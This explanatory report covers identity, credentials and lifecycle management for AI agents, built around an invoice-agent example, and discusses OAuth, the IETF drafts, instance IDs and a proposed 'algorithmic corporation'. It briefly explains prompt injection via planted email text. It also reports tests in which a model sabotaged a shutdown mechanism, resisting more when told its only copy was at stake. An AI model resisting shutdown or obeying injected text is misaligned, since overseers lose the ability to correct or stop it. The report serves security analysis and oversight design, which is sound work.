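# Accountability and lifecycle management for AI agents acting under their own identities

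## How computer systems identify software and limit what it may do

An AI agent is software that repeatedly calls a language model and uses tools until it has finished a task. The tools are functions in other systems, such as a database search or a command that sends an email, so an agent is of little use to an organisation without access to those systems. Many agents get access through an employee's login or an account shared by several programs. Some organisations instead give an agent its own identity, meaning an identifier, with credentials and permissions, that belongs only to that agent.

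Managing an agent's identity, usually called lifecycle management, means creating the identity, adjusting its permissions as the work changes, and shutting it down at the end. Accountability is the duty of a person or organisation to explain an action, correct it and bear its consequences. It depends on lifecycle management. For example, if nobody recorded which agent held which permissions in March, nobody can explain much about a payment misdirected that month. Organisations have decades of experience managing accounts for ordinary programs, but it is less clear how much of that experience applies to agents.

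Suppose a company's suppliers email their invoices to a shared mailbox. A clerk used to check each invoice against its purchase order and schedule the payment. The finance manager has had a developer build an invoice agent that reads the mailbox, matches invoices to orders and schedules payments. The agent has to use a mail server, a purchasing database and a payment system. The clerk handles any invoices the agent cannot match.

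### Identification, authentication and authorization

When a payment system receives a request to pay a supplier a certain amount on Friday, it has to establish who the sender purports to be (identification), whether the sender can prove that identity (authentication), and whether that sender may schedule payments (authorization). These steps are separate and each can fail on its own, although software completes them in a moment and people often confuse the terms.

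The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes Digital Identity Guidelines for federal agencies. Their *Glossary* (NIST, 2025) defines an identifier as a data object that belongs to one entity within a given context and never passes to another. The email address that serves as the visible name of a program's account in Google's cloud does not meet that last condition, because an administrator can delete the account and create a new one with the same address. According to Google's *Service accounts overview*, the new account gets none of the old one's permissions, because Google attaches permissions to a separate unique ID rather than to the address.

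NIST defines authentication as the process in which a claimant proves possession and control of something already bound to an account, such as a password or a cryptographic key. A login therefore proves only control of the password, though it is usually reasonable to infer that the right person is typing it. There is less evidence to support the inference that the right program is using a key, because a program has no face or fingerprint and a copy of its key works as well as the original.

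Authorization is the decision to grant access, which a system typically makes automatically by evaluating the attributes of a "subject". In general a subject can be a piece of software, but in these guidelines NIST restricts the word to natural persons. The institute has only begun to work out the equivalent for agents. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked companies and other interested parties how the same steps should apply to agents. They asked basic questions, such as what would count as strong authentication for an agent and whether the information that makes up its identity should be fixed or should last only as long as a task.

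None of these steps checks whether a request is sensible. If a fraudster emails a convincing forged invoice and the invoice agent schedules the payment, the payment system will send the money to the fraudster, because the identifier is right, the proof is valid and the permission covers the action. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) make the same point in *AI Identity*, a survey of the field, where they note that a running program's credential proves that it is a trusted process but does not guarantee what it will do next.

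### Credentials, tokens and API keys

An identifier such as "invoice-agent" is not secret, so anyone could type it. The invoice agent proves that the identifier is its own by presenting a credential. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and several security companies, requires a cryptographic link between the identifier and the credential. Commonly, the agent signs its messages with a private key, which it never sends, and the payment system checks the signature against the matching public key. Permissions are separate. They are set in the rules that govern the receiving system, where an administrator has entered that invoice-agent may schedule payments. The company can therefore replace the credential without changing the permissions, or remove a permission without invalidating the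 credential.

A token is a digital pass, usually with an expiry time, that states what its holder may do. The actions it allows are its scope. An agent can present its credential once, receive a token and use it for the next hour, much as a hotel guest shows a passport at check-in and then uses a key card. Like key cards, many tokens work for anyone who holds them. Google warns developers that its access tokens are bearer tokens, which are not tied to a particular application, so a second program that receives one, or a thief who finds it, can use it as the first program did.

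An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. An API key, a cruder form of identification, is a string of characters that a program sends with each request. In Google's cloud, a standard key links the request to a project so that Google knows whom to bill and whose quota to reduce. According to Google's *Manage API keys*, the key does not identify a caller to whom permissions could belong, so the access system cannot check whether the caller may do what it asks. Google also offers keys bound to a particular account, which make that check possible. But even a valid bound key shows only that the sender has the key. If the developer of the invoice agent pastes its key into a test script and a colleague borrows the script, the payment system receives the same string from the agent and the colleague.

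Like an API key, a private key proves only possession, but a program can use a private key without sending it to anyone. An API key goes out with every request and may end up in log files and other people's code. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys (keys that stay the same until somebody replaces them) an antipattern for agent identity, and add that they tend to be long-lived and awkward to replace. Yet in a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, static API keys, passwords and shared service accounts were the most common ways for agents to authenticate. Strata, the company that sponsored the survey, reports in *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026) that 44% of organisations rely on static keys for agents.

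### Service accounts and least privilege

A service account is an account that an organisation creates so that a program can use a system. It is the most familiar kind of non-human identity, a term for any identity belonging to software. A service account in Google's cloud has an identifier (the email address), credentials and permissions, as an employee's account does, but it has no password and nobody can sign in to it through a browser.

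A service account can hold permissions, and others can also hold permissions over it. An administrator can allow an employee to act as the service account, which gives the employee access to everything the account can reach. Google's list of the resulting abuses includes a wrongdoer acting through the account and leaving a trail that identifies only the account.

Under the standard rule of least privilege, such an account should hold only the permissions its task needs. The classic source for the rule is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and Google gives the same advice for service accounts today. Under this rule, the invoice agent could read one mailbox but not the whole mail server, look up purchase orders but not edit them, and schedule payments but not change a supplier's bank details. A thief who steals the agent's credential, or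 an agent that malfunctions, can then do only the damage those permissions allow.

Software is sometimes given more access than it needs for the sake of convenience. Some Google services create a default service account for new projects. That account may start with a role that lets it read and modify everything in the project, unless the customer has turned off this automatic grant. Google describes the grant as a convenience that its services do not need to work.

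### The parties in OAuth

Service accounts suit programs that work for the organisation as a whole, but a program often needs something that belongs to a particular person. For a long time, the simplest way to provide it was for the person to hand over a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes several problems with this method. The program has to store the password, and it gets far more access than it needs for as long as the password lasts. The person cannot shut out one program without changing the password, which shuts out all of them. A break-in at any one program exposes the password and all the data it protects.

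OAuth, now the widely used standard for this situation, replaces the password with a token. The program that wants access is the *client*. The *resource server* holds the data or carries out the action. The *authorization server* issues the token after authenticating the person and getting their approval. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She signs in at the authorization server, never at the printing service, and the printing service receives a token for the photos. Hardt gives her a fourth role, the *resource owner*, who can grant access.

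*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, treats an agent that calls outside services as an ordinary OAuth client. The invoice agent would be the client, the payment system the resource server, and the company's central login service the authorization server. The resource owner is less obvious. It could be the clerk, if the agent acts for her, but OAuth also lets a client obtain a token on its own behalf, under a prior arrangement, without anyone approving the request at the time.

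### Joiners, movers and leavers

Companies rarely have to remember to close an employee's account, because the account is tied to her employment. The company creates it when she joins, changes it when she moves to another department, and suspends or deletes it when she leaves. Google calls this the joiner-mover-leaver process. It works largely because the events that trigger it happen outside the IT department. Hiring an employee and ending her pay both leave records, even if nobody is thinking about her access.

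Programs are not hired and do not resign, so people may not notice when a service account is no longer used. Google recommends treating the account as part of the application it serves and retiring the two together, which is sound advice when each application has its own account. When several applications share an account and the company retires one of them, it may not be clear whether anything still needs the account. Google also suggests naming a contact person in the account's description field. That helps, but the field is free text and does not update when that person resigns. Memory is a poor substitute because companies have so many of these accounts. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies that found 144 of them for every human one.

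### The agent loop

The description of the invoice agent so far could fit any program. It is an agent because of the loop at its centre, which Kasselman and colleagues describe in steps. A user or another system gives the agent a request. The agent sends the language model the available context: its instructions, descriptions of the tools and the text of an invoice. The model's output indicates which tool to use, such as a search for the purchase order by the number printed on the invoice. The agent runs the tool, adds the result to the context and sends the updated context to the model. The loop repeats until the model's output, or a rule in the agent's own code, ends the task.

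The model and the agent are therefore different things. The program surrounding the model makes the calls and holds the credentials, and Kasselman and colleagues say the model must have no access to them. They are worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent will read, such as an email, and the model treats it as an instruction. A model that has never received the payment system's key cannot reveal it, but it may still steer the agent into making a call that the key permits.

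The loop also makes it harder to set permissions in advance. A conventional invoice program makes only the calls its developer wrote, so one can draw up its permissions by reading the code. An agent's calls depend on a model's output, which depends on what suppliers put in their emails. South contrasts a button click, which is a clear and auditable sign of what the user wants, with a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice, from which the agent has to work out both the task and how much authority came with it. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable when it goes into service. The difficulty is smaller for a narrow agent such as the invoice agent, which can call only the tools its developer connected, so the list of tools gives a first limit. An agent with a general command line or a web browser has no comparably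 short list of possible actions.

### Three ways to give an agent access

The company could let the invoice agent use the clerk's own login. This needs no setup, but it lets the agent do everything the clerk can do, including tasks unrelated to invoices. The payment system records the agent's payments as hers. When she leaves the company and her account closes, the agent stops working, which her colleagues may not expect.

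The agent could instead use an existing service account, such as the one that runs the finance department's nightly reports. It then no longer appears to be a person, but it inherits whatever access the reports needed. Google points out that its audit logs show the service account's name but not that of the application using it, so an investigator may be unable to tell the agent's actions from those of the reporting program.

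The remaining option is to give the agent its own identity, with permissions chosen for the invoice work. The payment system's records then identify the agent, and an administrator can revoke its access without affecting the clerk or the reports. This takes more effort to set up, and the company has one more non-human identity to manage.

In *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, another Cloud Security Alliance survey, Baron (2026) asked how organisations represent an agent when it acts. Many use more than one method. The most common, at 52%, was an application or workload identity, which identifies the running program that contains the agent. Shared service accounts followed at 43%, dedicated agent identities at 36% and human users' identities at 31%, while 12% were unsure. Workload identities are hard to place among the other three categories because an agent effectively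 has its own identity if it is the only agent in the program, but shares one if the program contains several.

These figures are rough. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release for the survey, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), reports that 228 IT and security professionals responded and that Aembit, which sells access management for agents, financed the project and helped write the questionnaire. Otsuka and colleagues cite a lower figure, 21.9%, for organisations that give agents independent identities, and report that 45.6% run agents on shared API keys. The wording of the questions may explain much of the gap. By either figure, a minority of organisations give agents their own identities.

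Suppose the company joins that minority. The invoice agent gets its own identifier and key, and permission to read the invoice mailbox, look up orders and schedule payments. Its authority still comes only from its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, which here is the company. The finance manager becomes its owner, the named person inside the company who is accountable for the identity.

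## What an agent's identity refers to

The company has entered the name "invoice-agent" in three systems, and the finance manager answers for whatever happens under it, but it is less obvious what the name refers to. The agent consists of a language model rented from a vendor, the program that calls it, a page of instructions, a file of notes about suppliers, and however many copies of the program are running that day. The company can replace any of these and leave the rest alone. An employee's account, by contrast, refers to a person, who remains the same person when she gets a promotion or learns a new system.

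### Five possible referents

An agent's name could refer to the model it runs on. An investigator who knows which model was behind a wrong payment can read the vendor's documentation and ask whether other customers have seen the same fault. But thousands of companies may use that model, each with its own instructions and tools, so knowing the model barely narrows down who sent the payment. An administrator who blocks the model also stops every other agent in the company that uses it.

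Kasselman and colleagues take an agent's identity to refer to the program, in a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. An IETF working group has since adopted it as the basis for its own draft. Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier, which must stay the same for as long as the program's identity lasts, because permissions and audit records depend on it. The program is a practical choice because it holds the key and an administrator can shut it down, but its identifier does not show which model or instructions it was using when it made a payment.

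An agent's identifier could also refer to just one part of a program. *Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth (editor's copy)* (Bu, 2026), a message to the working group's mailing list, separates the planner, which works in natural language, from the component that uses the credentials. In that design, the identifier would most naturally refer to the component that has the key.

Third, the name could refer to the job, so that whatever program handles invoices is "invoice-agent". Permissions are easy to derive from a job, and the company can replace the whole program without editing its access rules. But an investigator looking into a payment from last March would need other records to find out which program had the job then. The name could also refer to the operator, here the company. A supplier mostly wants to know the operator, because it needs somebody to complain to, but the operator's name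 does not help the company find out which of its own agents made the mistake.

The narrowest choice is a single running copy. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, made an early case for it.

### Identifiers for single instances

Chan and colleagues call a running copy of an AI system an instance. They define it by its context window (the text the model is working from) and the user who started it, so an instance is roughly one chat session. Two instances of the same system can behave quite differently if they have different instructions, if an attacker has hijacked one of them, or if one has malfunctioned. If Monday's run of the invoice agent reads a malicious email and Tuesday's does not, an investigator will want to tell the two apart. Chan and colleagues argue that existing mechanisms are usually too coarse for that, since an API token identifies a user or a device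 and a user account only separates one user's AI systems from another's.

"IDs for AI Systems" compares its proposed IDs to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and leads an inspector to its maintenance history. An ID for an AI system would consist of an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier has two parts, written system_identifier:instance_identifier, and every instance of a system shares the first part. The attributes could include test results, the instance's instructions, past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created it or that it created.

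In one example from Chan and colleagues, a user's agent creates sub-agents through several AI companies and directs them to make scam phone calls. The telephone service records each sub-agent's ID, and the police follow the links from these IDs back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might also identify them by tracking IP addresses, but more slowly.

But the links are easy to break. A user can open a new session and paste in the contents of the old one, and the company running the system may not notice the connection. Attackers can also attach someone else's ID to their own instances, which Chan and colleagues call instance spoofing. They suggest cryptographically binding each ID to the instance's outputs, but that would not help much if the rightful holder lends out the ID, which they list as a separate problem. They also advise investigators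 not to treat an ID as conclusive, because a false match could incriminate an innocent user who lacks the means to contest it.

### Five changes to the invoice agent

Suppose the vendor releases a better model and the developer switches the invoice agent to it. Under the IETF draft, the agent can keep its identifier because its program, owner and job are the same. Chan and colleagues would change the system part of the ID, because they regard ChatGPT running on GPT-4 as a different system from ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. Keeping the identifier is more convenient, since the company would otherwise have to set up new access rules in three systems with every release. But the finance manager let the agent schedule payments because she had seen the old model match invoices correctly, and that is weak evidence about the new one. The company should keep the identifier, record the model version with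 every action, and suspend the payment permission until the new model passes the same tests.

The IETF draft allows a system to check an agent's software and configuration before issuing or renewing a credential, and to refuse if something has changed. The check works only if the company can detect the change. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card, the public document that describes the model's behaviour and risks.

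Rewriting the instructions can change an agent's behaviour more than a new model does, and people may not notice, because it can be as simple as editing a text file. If the new instructions tell the agent to send every invoice above $10,000 to the clerk, it still has the same job and can keep its identity and permissions. If they tell it to negotiate payment terms with suppliers, it has a new job, which needs the finance manager's approval and preferably a separate identity, to keep the records of the two jobs apart. Chan and colleagues treat the instructions as an attribute, so an edit would show up in the ID without changing the identifier.

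When invoices pile up at the end of the quarter, the developer starts a hundred copies of the agent. If they all share one identifier and key, an administrator can stop them together, but when two of them pay the same invoice, the payment records do not show which two. If each has a separate identity, the company has a hundred identities to retire a week later. The IETF draft's rule of one identifier per agent does not by itself determine whether the copies are one agent or a hundred.

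A two-part identifier works fairly well for an agent that runs as many copies. The company attaches permissions to the part the copies share and uses the individual part in its records. The company also has to divide any limits in those permissions among the copies. If the payment system lets each of 100 copies schedule $20,000 a day, because that was the original's limit, together they can schedule $2 million a day.

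Next, the developer builds a replacement on different software and gives it the old agent's notes, which record, for example, that one supplier always bills in two instalments. A supplier might take the new agent for the old one, but it should still get a new identity and its own permissions. If permissions came with the notes, anyone who copied the file would gain access to the payment system.

However, the old agent's history should carry over to the new one. If a fraudster's email led the old agent to note that a fake supplier was genuine, the new agent has the same false note, and an investigator needs to know where it came from. Chan and colleagues would let a saved session keep its ID when a user reloads it, because earlier incidents and context help explain what it does next. A link from the new agent's record to the old one's would serve the same purpose here.

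Finally, the company moves the agent from supplier invoices to staff expense claims. It is safer to retire "invoice-agent" and create "expense-agent", with a cross-reference in each record, even if the code is the same. If the agent keeps its identifier, somebody has to find and remove every permission it held for the old job, and any they miss will stay in force, whereas a new identity starts with none. The finance manager may also no longer be the right owner. An employee who changes departments keeps her account because her name, her mail and her colleagues' habits are tied to it, but an agent has few such ties.

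### Persistent and task-length identities

The company could create a new identity for each day's batch of invoices and delete it that evening, instead of keeping one identity for the agent for months. A stolen key would then be useless by the next day, and the agent would not keep permissions from jobs it no longer does.

The company would create about 250 identities a year, which would split up the agent's history. If the agent overpaid one supplier slightly every week, the errors would be scattered across about fifty identities, and each would look like an isolated slip unless something linked those identities. The agent would also have no reputation. If one identity had made ten thousand correct payments, a payment system might reasonably raise its limit, although that record is worth less if the company has changed the model in the meantime. For a personal assistant, a long record also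 carries a privacy risk. Chan and colleagues warn that outsiders could follow its ID from one service to the next, much as cookies track people across websites.

Booth and colleagues asked in a concept paper whether the metadata of an agent's identity should be fixed or ephemeral, and whether the identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session by co-author Galluzzo (2026). NIST has not announced an answer. According to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, by NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the center has released a summary of the comments and is still inviting more.

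NIST's blog post *Back to the Future*, which draws on the comments, calls for agents to have unique identifiers, with credentials and permissions bound to the identity of the user or system operating them. It adds that short-lived agents are common and need short-lived credentials and authorizations.

Kasselman and colleagues combine a stable identifier with credentials that expire quickly and renew automatically. The agent's records then stay under one name, while a stolen key soon stops working. However, permissions that the company grants to the identifier last until somebody removes them or they reach their own expiry date. The answer to NIST's question probably differs from one piece of metadata to another. The owner's name should stay on record after a task ends, the task description need not, and the model version should change whenever the model does.

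### Why the law might need to count agents

Inside one company, what an agent's identity refers to is largely a matter of convenience, because the company controls all the agents and can change its choice. The choice is harder when agents belonging to strangers work together. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to survey nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The survey agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

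Law professors Arbel and Salib and philosopher Goldstein distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties each action to a human principal. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems into separate agents, each with a stable and coherent set of goals.

Some legal scholars think the thin kind is enough, since the law could then hold the responsible humans liable. Arbel and colleagues disagree, because the human may be abroad, bankrupt or dead. More importantly, even a careful user cannot foresee or monitor every decision an agent makes, and an agent that needed constant monitoring would hardly be worth using. When a shop employee commits murder, the law punishes the employee, who knew of the plan and could have prevented it by not carrying it out. They argue that the law should be able to act on AI agents directly for the same reason, for example by confiscating assets they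 control. In their view, this does not require agents to be conscious, because an agent that pursues goals already adapts to obstacles such as slow hardware and would adapt to penalties too.

A penalty deters only if it affects the agent that did the harm. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If instead both twins are satisfied as long as either one gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes while Betty keeps committing them. The law then has to punish both twins as if they were one agent. How many agents the law should count therefore depends on which of them share goals.

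Arbel and colleagues give six reasons why it is difficult to establish what an AI agent's identity refers to. A swarm of copies might be one agent or many. Models from different companies can work together as a unit. An agent's model, instructions and context can change piece by piece, with no obvious point at which it becomes a different agent. Some instances last for a single task and others for years. A developer can copy a model alone or with its whole conversation, and it may be unclear which one is the original. Finally, nobody can reliably determine an AI system's goals from its internal workings, so observers have to infer them from behaviour, and two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

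There is a little experimental evidence about whether models treat their copies as part of themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy, those that already resisted shutdown resisted more often. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. That is possible, but this information may also have raised resistance by drawing attention to the shutdown.

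### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, that would avoid the need to answer these questions directly. Humans would own it, with their names on record, but AIs would run it. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

When someone creates an A-corp, an AI manager receives a private "owner" key that lets it do anything the A-corp may legally do. The manager can issue tokens with narrower scope to other AIs, so that one can inspect network settings without changing them and another can spend up to $100. A bank that receives a request checks the signature and the scope, but does not have to know whether the same agent sent earlier requests.

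Philosophers have long debated whether psychological continuity, meaning connected memories, beliefs and intentions, makes someone the same person over time. If the law applied that test to agents, a court might have to decide whether an upgraded model with an old agent's memory was still that agent. With an A-corp, the court would attribute an action to it if, and only if, the owner key or a token derived from that key authorised the action. The A-corp could not plead that a sub-agent had exceeded its authority, because the sub-agent would have no separate legal existence.

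This achieves thin identification directly, since the key can be traced to the A-corp and the A-corp to its owners. Thick identification is supposed to emerge over time. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp holds both. The manager therefore has reason to give broad permissions only to AIs that share its goals, because others might spend the money on their own projects or incur damages that the A-corp has to pay. A-corps whose managers choose badly will run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect each surviving A-corp to behave like a single agent with coherent goals, so that a fine would influence the AIs in charge of it.

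The first half of the proposal is fairly convincing. If the invoice agent ran an A-corp, a supplier would know which legal entity it was dealing with even if the developer replaced the agent's model or started a hundred copies. The second half is speculative. No A-corp exists, and the argument relies on economic theory and a comparison with ordinary firms, but ordinary firms can survive for years with managers who disagree about the firm's purpose. An A-corp whose managers disagreed could also injure people before its money ran out, leaving little to compensate the victims.

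Arbel and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that if an AI's goals differ from those of the A-corp's human owner, the owner has little natural reason to let the AI spend the A-corp's assets on its own goals, and may withdraw the assets and close the A-corp. They suggest that the owner of a profitable A-corp might choose to pay its AIs a kind of salary. An AI without a salary would have less to lose from a fine.

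### Stolen and shared keys

A system that recognises an entity by its keys will also recognise a thief who has them. Arbel and colleagues accept a version of this, in which a manager who gives broad permissions to an AI that misuses them has no legal recourse. They expect this to make managers careful. That is reasonable where the manager chose whom to trust, but harsher where a thief got the key through a software flaw the manager could not have known about, because the thief's contracts and crimes would then count as the A-corp's own.

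For theft, they offer only an analogy with the workplace chat service Slack. If someone steals the laptop of an employee called Clara, the IT department revokes her token and nobody else needs new credentials. This works because the department can recognise Clara without her token, for example by walking over to her desk. An A-corp's manager could revoke a sub-agent's stolen token in much the same way.

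A thief who copied the owner key could revoke everyone else's tokens, and a bank checking signatures could not tell the thief from the manager. Somebody would have to identify the rightful manager from evidence other than the key, which brings back the problem of identity that the A-corp was meant to avoid. The human owner is the obvious person to do this, since her legal identity is already established. But Arbel and colleagues do not describe how she would replace a stolen key, or what would happen to contracts the thief had signed in the meantime.

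Agents might also share a key on purpose. Arbel and colleagues expect agents with conflicting goals to race to spend the A-corp's money until it collapses. However, a manager could rent out access to an A-corp with few assets, much as a user might lend an ID in the scheme of Chan and colleagues. The tenants could commit fraud, let the A-corp take the penalty and move on to another. Arbel and colleagues list criminal evasion through identity-switching among the objections they will address, but they never reply to it. Their closest response is a footnote on whether AIs would create huge numbers of A-corps, which cites the cost of registering and funding each one. That cost would deter fraud only if it exceeded what the tenants expected to steal.

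## The argument from service accounts to AI agents

Nobody has a long record of how organisations look after AI agents with their own identities, so many security writers use the experience with service accounts to predict what will happen. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Organisations manage their existing non-human identities badly.
2. The causes are structural. A program never resigns, so nothing prompts anyone to close its account. Often nobody in particular is responsible for the account. And people hesitate to remove access in case something stops working.
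3. Agent identities share these causes.
4. Organisations create agent identities faster than they created service accounts.
5. Therefore the same failures will recur with agents, on a larger scale.

The conclusion does not strictly follow, because agents might differ from service accounts in some way that prevents the failures. Even if it is true, it could mislead organisations into preparing only for the failures seen with service accounts, when agents may also fail in new ways.

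### Counting non-human identities

Writers often support the claim of bad management with the ratio of non-human to human identities. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) puts it at more than 80 to 1 and mentions ratios as high as 144 to 1. Other recent papers give 20 to 1 or 43 to 1.

The figure of 144 comes from Entro, a company that sells security products for non-human identities. Cabra (2025) explains in *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl* that Entro analysed the identities in real corporate systems. This is better than asking people to guess, but the data reflect Entro's own customers. Entro's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025) gives a ratio of 92 to 1 for the year before, which means a rise of 56%, but Cabra reports that the number of non-human identities rose by only 44%. If both figures are right, either the number of human identities fell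 by about 8% or Entro's customers changed between the two counts.

Survey respondents estimated the figure of 20 to 1. The vendor AppViewX published it in *Half of Enterprises Surveyed Have Experienced a Security Breach*, with commentary from the analyst firm Enterprise Strategy Group. The survey covered 367 professionals in North America, according to IT Brew's *Why securing non-human identities should be top of mind right now* (2024). In *The Human-Machine Identity Blur*, Janani (2025) divides 250,000 machine identities in an average enterprise by 5,800 human ones to get 43 to 1, and also quotes ratios of 40 and 45 to 1. Janani is an independent researcher but relies largely on industry surveys, including some by identity vendors.

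The ratios differ partly because people count different things. Silverfort's *Insecurity in the shadows* puts the overall ratio at about 50 to 1. Silverfort also reports that service accounts make up 35% of the average company's user accounts in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts, or roughly one service account for every two other accounts. The larger figure includes secrets such as API keys. The invoice agent would count once if only accounts were included, but adding its keys, certificates and tokens might bring the count to five.

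The ratio also depends on which companies are sampled. Silverfort found ratios of 30 to 50 in companies that combine their own servers with cloud services, and higher ones in companies that use several clouds. A figure from one vendor's customers is therefore weak evidence about companies in general, but people tend to leave out its source when they repeat it. For example, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes 144 to 1 as a global average that includes small businesses, but Entro's sample does not support that description.

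The newest ratio is also the hardest to believe. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), a survey of 2,930 cybersecurity decision-makers, reports 109 machine identities per human, of which 79 are AI agents and 30 are everything else. Palo Alto Networks' earlier *The 82:1 Problem* put the total at 82. Unless most of those 82 were already agents, the number of other machine identities per human has fallen sharply, yet respondents name machine identities as a main cause of growth. They also expect human identities to grow by 56% in a year. Few companies plan to hire that many people, so respondents were either guessing or counting something other than employees.

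Entro, AppViewX, Silverfort and Palo Alto Networks all sell products for managing these identities, and an alarming ratio helps them make sales. But even an accurate ratio would be poor evidence of bad management. If the finance department replaces one account shared by five programs with five accounts, each with only the permissions its program needs, security improves even though the ratio rises.

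### How well organisations manage them

Figures on what organisations do with the accounts are more useful. Security teams are supposed to rotate credentials, or replace them on a schedule, so that a stolen one eventually stops working. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, reports in its *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) that 92% of organisations fail to rotate most of their non-human credentials every 90 days. That figure seems too high, because it appears to include everyone except the 8% that rotate more than three quarters of them. According to ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*, 59% rotate fewer than half and 15% don't know. Still, 59% is a majority, and it comes from an organisation whose main business is not identity software.

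BetaNews' *Why non-human identities are a security priority* (2025) reports Silverfort's finding that 40% of non-human identities in the cloud have no owner. Cabra reports that 7.5% of machine identities in the cloud are between five and ten years old, longer than the typical employee stays in a job. An account is more likely to lack an owner if the person who set it up has left, though age alone proves little, because a ten-year-old program may still need its account.

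Surveys by two vendors give very different answers about whether companies can find these identities, and either result could help sell the vendors' products. Only 5.7% of security leaders told Silverfort that they know where all of theirs are and what they do. In Delinea's *Identity Security Report 2026* (2026), 82% of organisations were very confident that they could discover the ones with access to production systems (the systems that run the business). Delinea asked an easier question, and it doubts the answer because fewer than a third of organisations check in real time that discovery works.

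The first premise is still probably true. Security staff have little reason to make their own departments look worse than they are, and a training institute and several competing vendors have found similar neglect. The data are too weak to establish a precise rate or to show whether the neglect is getting worse.

### Whether the causes are structural

The fear of breaking something has the most direct support. According to ITPro, SANS found that teams often leave powerful keys unchanged for months or years because replacing them might cut off a service. Their caution is understandable, since the developer would quickly be blamed if replacing a key stopped the payment system, whereas an old key causes no trouble on most days.

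Unclear ownership is harder to establish. Janani reports that security teams are responsible for machine identities in 53% of cases, development teams in 28% and platform teams in 14%, and treats this spread as a governance gap. But a development team may be the right owner for an account that its own program uses. Silverfort's figure of 40% with no owner is better evidence of unclear ownership.

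*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that agents have no joiner-mover-leaver process either. One of Palo Alto Networks' respondents described logins that stay active for years after a project ends.

However, the lack of a leaving date cannot be the whole explanation, because companies also manage employees' accounts badly. In the same survey, 96% of respondents said that people in their organisation have far more access than their jobs require, and one complained that former employees can still get in. If companies neglect these accounts even though employees have managers and leaving dates, giving the invoice agent an owner and an end date will help less than the argument implies.

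The evidence that companies create agents faster is limited. Palo Alto Networks' respondents expect the number of agents to grow by 85% over the next year, not much more than the 77% they expect for machine identities. More agents also don't necessarily mean more forgotten ones. Lombardo notes in *Assembly Required* that most agent instances run for seconds or minutes, and if they share one identity, the company has only that identity to retire.

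There are early signs that companies are neglecting agents in the same way. SANS found that 73% of organisations were deploying agents or other automation that needs credentials, but no single safeguard, such as approvals or audit trails, was used by more than 40%. Palo Alto Networks found that fewer than half had a process for revoking agents' credentials, although 91% believed they could contain a compromised agent quickly.

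### NIST's list of old mistakes

In its essay of 27 August 2026, "Back to the Future", NIST argues that early agent deployments are repeating mistakes that identity specialists have spent decades trying to eliminate. It names five practices:

- People share their own logins with agents, so that nobody can tell who did what.
- Developers give agents API keys and tokens that last for months, and leave them in configuration files and logs where others can find them.
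- Organisations grant broad access because narrow permissions take more work.
- Employees run agents on their own computers under their own accounts, which gives the agents everything the employee can reach.
- Companies rely too heavily on a person to approve what the agent does, and people who see too many requests start to approve them without reading.

NIST blames haste, saying that companies want to show a return on their investment in AI and that the insecure method is often the fastest. The structural explanation, that agents don't resign, doesn't account for people sharing passwords with them. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Mistakes made in haste should become rarer once the secure method is as easy as the insecure one, but forgotten accounts will keep accumulating until somebody is responsible for closing them.

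A commenter from Atsign, a company with its own identity system for agents, wrote under the essay that each practice was "the fastest way to get an agent working on a Friday afternoon". The commenter doubted that guidance would change this. NIST partly agrees, saying that consumers will keep sharing credentials unless the secure option is also the easy one.

The essay gives no figures on how common each practice is. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026) reaches the same view, concluding from a survey that AI magnifies existing identity risks and does not create a new kind of identity. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, similarly thought that much of the discussion at an IETF meeting in San Francisco covered old problems, now at greater speed and scale.

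### Where agents differ from service accounts

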